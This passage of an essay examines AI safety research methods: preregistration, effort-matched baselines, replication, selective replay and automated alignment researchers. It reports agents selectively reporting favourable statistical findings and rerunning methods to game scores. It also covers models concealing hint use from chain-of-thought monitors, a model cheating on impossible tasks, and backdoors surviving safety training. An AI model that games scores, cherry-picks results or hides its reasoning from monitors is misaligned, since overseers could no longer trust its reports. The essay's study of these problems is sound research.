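| Automated grader | Its version and instructions, and what to do when it refuses or graders disagree |
| Exclusions | How to treat malformed, refused and filtered answers |
| Robustness checks | Every variant, with a commitment to report all of them |
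| Pilot work | How many prompts and models they have already tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis |

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Nine models, several prompts and questions, and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 combinations. Some combinations showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed no effect, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

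A safety comparison would also need entries on training, covering the search range and number of trials for each method, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and separate seeds for tuning and testing. Vaccaro considers ordinary machine learning benchmarks less exposed to this problem because their test sets and measures are fixed. Safety teams have less of that protection because they often choose the benchmark, prompt format and grader themselves.

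Preregistered studies in psychology report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Vaccaro takes this as early evidence that preregistration works. The difference is consistent with that, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways or test riskier ideas, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to preregistration.

Some safety researchers have adopted part of the practice. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a preregistered threshold of 5% of cases, above which a change in the judges' verdicts counts as practically important. This prevents the researchers from deciding afterwards that a smaller change is important, but a threshold alone doesn't restrict which prompts or judges they try.

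### Can anyone preregister exploratory work?

Method development is mostly exploration. A team may not know in advance that its model will give garbled answers or that its grader will misread polite refusals, and a plan written before the team learned this would commit it to a bad experiment. Critics also worry that strict plans would discourage people from following up on surprising results.

Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore as much as they like, provided they label the work as exploratory. They can also plan in stages, with rules for what to do after each one. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, the researchers give the model more context, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder questions. The natural time for a safety team to register its plan is after development and before the final comparison. The team freezes both recipes and the grader, then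 trains with new seeds and scores the models on questions it has not used.

This requires a few extra runs and a set of held-out questions, and it removes most selection inflation from the final score. It does little about unequal tuning. A team could register a plan to compare its carefully developed recipe with one run of the baseline at default settings, follow the plan exactly, and get the same misleading gap. Reviewers could at least see the imbalance in the plan before the results arrived.

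A team could also explore in secret and register only the version that worked. The entry for pilot work addresses this, but like a checklist, it depends on the team being honest. Another objection is that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying many versions. Training runs cost more than a dollar, but rescoring saved answers with a different grader may not, so Vaccaro's point applies to many of the choices a safety team makes after training.

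### A study that also matches human effort

Counting trials doesn't measure the work people do in deciding what to try. In the invented study, someone read the garbled answers and changed the prompt format. This may have taken an hour and a single run, yet it could have raised the score more than the whole search over learning rates. Automatic tuners reduce this problem because a program picks the trials from a range set in advance. But automatically varying the learning rate won't reveal that the code also trains the model on the user's questions.

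A safety study could match this effort as well as the runs.

1. Before tuning starts, the organisers fix the grader, the tuning questions, the held-out questions and a budget for each method, such as 24 runs and 80 hours of work.
2. Everyone logs each run, including crashes, and each hour, with a note on what it achieved. Time that the inventors spent before the study goes into a separate column. Any repair to a shared part, such as the grader, applies to both methods.
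3. The inventors tune the new method. A second team gets the same runs and hours for the baseline, and receives credit if the baseline does well.
4. Each team writes a recipe, including a rule for choosing settings. People who invented neither method follow both recipes with new seeds and without asking the teams for help.
5. The same people apply both recipes, unchanged, to a model that neither team has used. The rule for choosing settings stays the same, although it may pick a different learning rate.

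Suppose the invented study continued in this way, with enough runs at each stage to make noise negligible.

| Stage | New method | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Equal runs and hours | 82% | 79% | 3 points |
| Outsiders follow the recipes | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Outsiders use a new model | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

Five of the original eight points came from unequal effort. The new method loses three points when outsiders use it, while the baseline loses one, so two more points depended on knowledge that the inventors had not written down. On the new model the gap widens again, because the baseline's recipe transfers badly. A developer with a model like that would have good reason to choose the new method, even though most of the published gain had disappeared.

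Real results would be less clear. In the most variable case that Fraser and colleagues measured, scores had a standard deviation of four points across training runs. With that much variation, detecting a three-point gap would take about 28 runs per method.

Researchers have already tried several parts of this design separately.

| Part of the design | Closest attempt |
|---|---|
| Similar searches for every method | Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least 24 settings for each of eight preference methods |
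| A count of all runs | K-Veritas registers failed and interrupted runs |
| A strong baseline from people who want it to win | Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted Rainbow after SimPLe had beaten it |
| Outsiders apply the method | Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven defences |
| A test on something new | AlgoPerf adds unseen tasks, and Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 out of method development |

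Equal human hours for the two sides remain a proposal, as does the combination of all five steps in one safety study.

### Are hours comparable, and who can afford them?

An hour from an expert can be worth a week from a beginner. Let N and B be the scores that the new method and the baseline would reach with an average team, and let x and y be the extra points that two particular teams contribute through skill. If the first team tunes the new method and the second tunes the baseline, the gap is

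(N + x) − (B + y) = (N − B) + (x − y)

The result mixes the methods with the teams. If both teams instead tune both methods, each team's skill cancels out of its own gap:

(N + x) − (B + x) = N − B

One team should start with the new method and the other with the baseline, so that practice gained in the first half helps both methods equally. Neither team should include the new method's inventors, because the calculation assumes that skill helps both methods by the same amount. Someone who has worked with PPO for years will get more out of PPO than out of a method they learned last week. Equal hours can't correct for that, and two teams are too few to measure it. The teams can at least record each person's experience in the log, so that readers can judge whether they were competent with the baseline.

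The cost objection is more serious. The original invented study took 17 training runs. The full design would use 24 tuning runs and five final runs for each of the two methods, or 58 in total. If each recipe calls for six tuning runs and five final ones, the outsiders would need 22 runs on the old model and 22 on the new one. That brings the total to 102 runs, six times the original number, and the second team and the outsiders would also have to be paid.

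Some of this is avoidable. Each team could drop bad settings early, as the results of Mahadik and colleagues suggest for DPO. If it stopped all 24 runs after a quarter of training and completed only the best six, its search would use as much compute as 10.5 full runs. The outsiders could also skip the old model and start with the new one. This would save another 22 runs, but if the method then failed, nobody could tell whether the recipe was incomplete or the method doesn't transfer.

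A small group can also match the effort by tuning its own method less. With 17 runs, it could give eight to each method and keep one in reserve. This requires no extra computing, but the result applies only to that small number of runs, and a method that needs careful tuning may look worse than it would after a longer search. The group can split its working hours equally too, with someone other than the inventor in charge of the baseline.

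## Repeating the search: replication by people and by AI agents

Researchers have to plan an effort-matched comparison before they start. Once a method is published, others can check it only by repeating some of the work, and the part they repeat determines which hidden effort they can uncover.

### What replication can repeat

The quickest check is to rerun the original code. Using the same seeds and data order mainly shows that the files are complete and produce the published number. Using new seeds and questions can also reveal whether that number was inflated by selecting results that were high by chance.

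Writing new code from the paper's description takes longer but reveals more. If the result depends on a detail the paper left out, the new code will lack that detail and the score will change. The people rewriting the code are also more likely to notice a bug. But if their score is lower, they have to find out whether the mistake is in the old code or in their own.

Neither check repeats the search that led to the method. To repeat the search, researchers would start from the same base model with the same budget and make every choice again, for both the baseline and the new method. The table applies this to the invented study.

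| What others repeat | What they could discover | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The winning run, with fresh seeds and questions | The 82% was partly luck | Whether tuning would help the baseline |
| The method, with new code | The score depends on the new prompt format | How many settings the team tried |
| The search, for both methods | The baseline catches up when someone tunes it | What the original team actually did |

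People rarely repeat a whole search because it takes about as much effort as the original project, and anyone who has read the paper already knows which learning rate worked best.

### A complaint without names

A student wrote on the forum LessWrong that they and their colleagues had trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. The student thought one popular paper was mostly false and that its good results came from a very specific evaluation setup. The student estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year.

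The post named no papers. When readers asked for names, the student replied that naming one without a detailed explanation would be in bad taste, and that the explanation would take about ten hours to prepare. One reader objected that, without examples, the post was indistinguishable from noise. The post is very weak evidence about how often safety papers fail, because nobody can check it.

One commenter had contributed to *Sleeper Agents*, which showed that deliberately trained bad behaviour can survive safety training. Many follow-up experiments have not found this, and the commenter did not fully understand why. The original models are not public, which makes the question harder to settle. Another commenter tried to build on a different paper and needed far more than 25 hours.

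In the discussion, one researcher worried that critics would confuse misleading papers with fragile ones, whose results are basically sound but depend on details the authors never wrote down. The student answered that a fragile result can become misleading, depending on what the paper claims, and that the purpose of a replication is to get the result without those unwritten details.

If a paper claims only that a method can work, a failed replication by people who lack the know-how doesn't refute it. But if the paper recommends the method to developers, they will have to make it work from its written description, so any missing details are a defect in the paper.

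### Replications that succeeded

In the summer of 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship for replicating safety research, the kind of programme the student had proposed. Many of its most interesting results came from repeating experiments on newer models, and some of the original findings held up well.

One of these concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Emmons and colleagues had given Google's Gemini models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When a hint required a calculation, they followed it much less often and wrote out the calculation when they did. This matters for safety because a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch only what the model writes down.

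In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. With simple hints, every model concealed its use of the hint, at rates 3 to 38 percentage points above how often it chose the same answers without a hint. With complex hints, the rate was at most 5 points above that baseline.

Dhoot also changed the test by keeping only questions that the model could usually answer without a hint. This roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints. Without the filter, the rate was close to that in the original study. The main finding therefore holds under a reasonable change to the test, but the exact rate depends on which questions are kept.

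These experiments measured how existing models behave, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons between training methods. Second Look's practical problems apply to both kinds of study. Its fellows found incomplete code, unreleased code, and settings that differed from those in the paper, and writing up the results sometimes took longer than the engineering. Once the code works, Second Look expects a rerun on a new model to cost between nothing and $5,000. A reader of its plans pointed out that a newer model may have been trained on the paper and may recognise the experiment.

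Redwood Research used an automated system to replicate an earlier Anthropic study of hints, with people supplying almost all the ideas for experiments. The main pattern held, but the figures for DeepSeek-R1 did not. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than the original paper had reported, and Redwood Research could not explain why. R1 also acknowledged using hints much more often than reported. The grader may explain this second difference, because the original paper did not publish the grader's instructions and Redwood Research had to write its own. When Redwood Research used Claude 3 Opus as the grader, a model from about the time of the original study, the result came close to the published one.

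The automated system made mistakes too. At first it left out one of the two question sets, and it drafted instructions for the grader to assume concealment when in doubt. The person in charge spent about 28 hours on the project, including 22 to 24 on the report, which involved correcting graphs and checking results.

### Resetting the researcher

Gelman and Loken could only infer what a researcher would have done with different data. If the researcher is an AI agent, others can reset it, give it different data and see what it does. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) introduces selective replay, a method that uses this to detect and correct selective reporting.

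1. An agent analyses the full data and reports one finding, with its p-value u and the code that calculates it.
2. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the data and run that code on each. A sample is favourable if its p-value is u or lower.
3. They reset the agent and let it start again on samples of both kinds, with the original instructions and no memory of the first run.
4. Once the agent has committed to an analysis, they ask whether it uses the same statistical model and tests the same hypothesis as the first one.
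5. They calculate how often the agent chose the original analysis on favourable samples, a₁, and on the others, a₀.

The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If there is no real effect, a valid p-value is u or lower in a share u of data sets. The numerator is therefore the chance that the analysis gives a p-value of u or lower and the agent chooses it, and the denominator is the total chance that the agent chooses it. If the agent ignores the results when choosing, a₁ equals a₀ and the formula returns u.

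Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to a classic economics data set on fast-food restaurants before and after a rise in the minimum wage. They asked an agent running GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. The agent reported that the rise had increased employment (p = 0.025). In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, which raises the p-value to 0.043. Allowing for uncertainty from the number of replays, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the finding was no longer clearly significant.

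A second model judged 98.5% of the agent's minimum-wage analyses methodologically sound. A reviewer reading them one at a time would have found little wrong, because the problem was when the agent chose each analysis.

### How often agents select

To measure false positives, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Some of the data came from a simulated job programme. For the rest, they took data from three published studies and either shuffled the treatment among participants or invented a treatment that never took place. The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's finding was significant at the 5% level.

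| Data | Agent's own p-value | After selective replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated job programme | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Workplace wellness | 100.0% | 8.8% |
| Financial information for mothers | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| Consumer choices | 94.1% | 8.8% |

The job programme had 18 outcomes. If the tests were independent, testing each outcome once would give at least one false positive about 60% of the time. The agent must therefore have varied other choices too, such as the subgroup or control variables. Each published study supplied only 34 data sets, so corrected rates of 0% and 8.8% are both compatible with the intended 5%.

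Other models selected results less often, but still far too often. On the simulated data, GPT-6.1-Sol reported a significant finding 88% of the time, compared with 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

On the minimum-wage data, by contrast, Sonnet showed no measurable selection. It declined to lead with the most compelling result, explaining that the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence. It mentioned the famous original paper in 18.7% of its logs, but it behaved almost the same way when the researchers disguised the data. The largest difference in the study, from no selection to 100%, is between different models, but Sonnet's behaviour also varied between tasks, so good behaviour on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

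Agents sometimes correct their own p-values for the number of tests they ran. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas selective replay gave 0.053. The agent's count depended on the data, ranging from 6 to 194 across the replays. The count also left out analyses the agent would have run on other samples. On the simulated data, the four models never gave a corrected p-value as the official result, even when their reports contained one.

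Selective replay makes real effects harder to detect. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. The method also fails if the agent almost never repeats its original choice, as happened with 19 of the 99 simulated data sets. The correction assumes fixed instructions, so it can't account for a person who reads the results and rewrites the prompt.

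A safety team could use fairly little compute to apply the method to choices made after training. An agent could use saved answers to choose the grader and the exclusion rule again on random subsets of the questions. This would correct for gains that came from selecting favorable noise, but not for a badly tuned baseline, because every replay would use the same baseline.

### Many agents with the same data

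Researchers can also give different agents the same data. This resembles a multiverse analysis in which the agents propose the analysis options. Human teams had already used a shared dataset to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, the teams' results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones and correlated strongly with the teams' views on immigration policy.

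Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents told to adopt different political views. Twelve of 17 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 17 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. Gunsilius and colleagues got much the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but agents using two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, never reported a significant effect in line with their assigned view.

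The newer agents still chose analyses based on their results. GPT-6-Luna, working for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank, reported that immigration was associated with lower support for helping the unemployed. It had compared six outcomes and chosen the one with the clearest negative estimate. About 12% of the 811 analyses considered by agents with various instructions gave a result at least as negative, so this one looked unremarkable. In selective replay, the agent was two and a half times as likely to choose the analysis on favourable samples as on the others. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still below 0.05.

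Agreement among agents can therefore be misleading. If they all prefer whichever outcome looks strongest, they may settle on the same lucky result.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can also develop the safety training methods themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per method, and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, combined across benchmarks.

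The agents produced 1,601 methods. Before training, an agent had to describe each method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result. Readers therefore get a list of the failed attempts, which almost no human project provides.

The records also show agents trying to exploit luck. A monitor flagged 39 of the methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. A human team that trains its best recipe five times and reports the highest score is doing much the same thing, but usually leaves no record of it.

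Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each winning score is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150. Suppose four benchmarks have 200 questions each and the untrained model scores 50% on all of them. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be inflated by about nine points on the study's scale. The real inflation is probably lower, since the methods differed in quality and were tested on the same questions.

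### Was the effort matched?

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in technical AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the agents and researchers worked under very different conditions.

| For each failure | Agents | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods scored | About 150 | About 4 |
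| Feedback | Scores after every attempt | None |
| Working time | Up to 240 agent-hours | About 32 hours at most |
| Labour cost | At most $960 | About $4,800 at most |

The totals are calculated from the study's time limits and its hourly rates of $4 for an agent and $150 for a researcher, with the 28 researchers' hours divided evenly among the seven failures. They exclude the cost of the processors. The agents had far more attempts, but the researchers cost more, so whether the effort was matched depends on the unit used to measure it. The agents first overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, or about 32 agent-hours, which is roughly the researchers' maximum. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison because the agents could learn from their scores and the researchers could not.

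Another of their experiments compared human and agent ideas with more nearly equal search effort. They started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction, on the same failures and models. Both groups reached similar scores, so the agents' lead over the researchers probably came mostly from repeated testing rather than better initial ideas. The evidence is not conclusive, because agents that started from a human idea could abandon it after a fair try.

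The 30 runs without a human idea are also a rare case of researchers repeating a whole search several times. Selective replay would require many more repeats. Gunsilius and colleagues used at least 240 replays for each agent analysis. At $960 per search, 240 replays would cost about $230,000 for one failure, excluding processors.

### What the held-out results settle

Each failure had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. In all ten cases, the method that ranked first on the agents' own benchmarks beat the untrained model on the held-out one. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about one time in a thousand, so selecting the method with the luckiest scores can't explain the improvement as a whole.

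Some of these tests were closer to the agents' benchmarks than others. For jailbreaks, the held-out test used a different dataset and grader, while for power seeking it used other games from the same collection. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran Petri, in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke the misbehaviour and grades the answers. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. They also helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for these further tests, but they did not select anything based on the Petri results.

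All of these comparisons are with an untrained model, so they don't show that the agents' methods beat existing ones after an equal search. Most of what the agents used was already known. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. The gains look real and are still useful to a developer who only needs a safer model, but they may come mainly from searching hard among known techniques.

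The methods may also have made the model somewhat less capable. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the trained model scored clearly below the untrained one on a general test, which in practice meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and with five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

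An earlier experiment shows why a single held-out success is not enough. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* tested the two best weak-to-strong methods that agents had found on chat tasks on mathematics and programming. The best method recovered 94% of the performance gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but lowered performance in programming.

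### Errors that no score reveals

Agents can search so well in these experiments because a program scores each attempt. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research has no such score, and that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone.

1. Developers want to know how likely it is that a new model secretly pursues goals of its own. They can't test this by putting the model where it could do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests.
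2. Someone has to judge what those substitutes reveal and how to combine them. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so training agents on human approval passes the flaws on.
3. The errors that remain are hard to find. Training removes the ones that reviewers notice, and agents also make mistakes that no human would think to look for.
4. In most sciences, later experiments correct earlier mistakes. Here, a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

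Combining studies that share an assumption can lead to overconfidence, even if each study is otherwise sound. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies all find it safe. If each study is three times as likely to give that result for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and the studies are independent, the probability that the model is safe rises above 99.99%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would find any model safe. An unsafe model would then pass all ten at least 10% of the time, so the probability that the model is safe can't exceed 91%. Repeating the studies with the same agent would not help, because every repeat would rely on the same assumption.

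Selective replay has the same limit. It corrects a p-value for the way an agent chose its analysis, but it assumes the analysis would have been valid if chosen in advance. If a benchmark doesn't measure honesty, each replay will use the same faulty benchmark.

Human researchers make such errors too, and the claim that agents will make worse ones is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite current examples of bad behaviour, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, but accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because of this argument. They warn that their results may not extend to research without clear scores, so their success doesn't refute the argument.

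Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to test the prediction. One is to give agents the notes and code from finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and compare how well agents and people continue the work. Another is to have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and have a second team, with help from other agents, try to find them.
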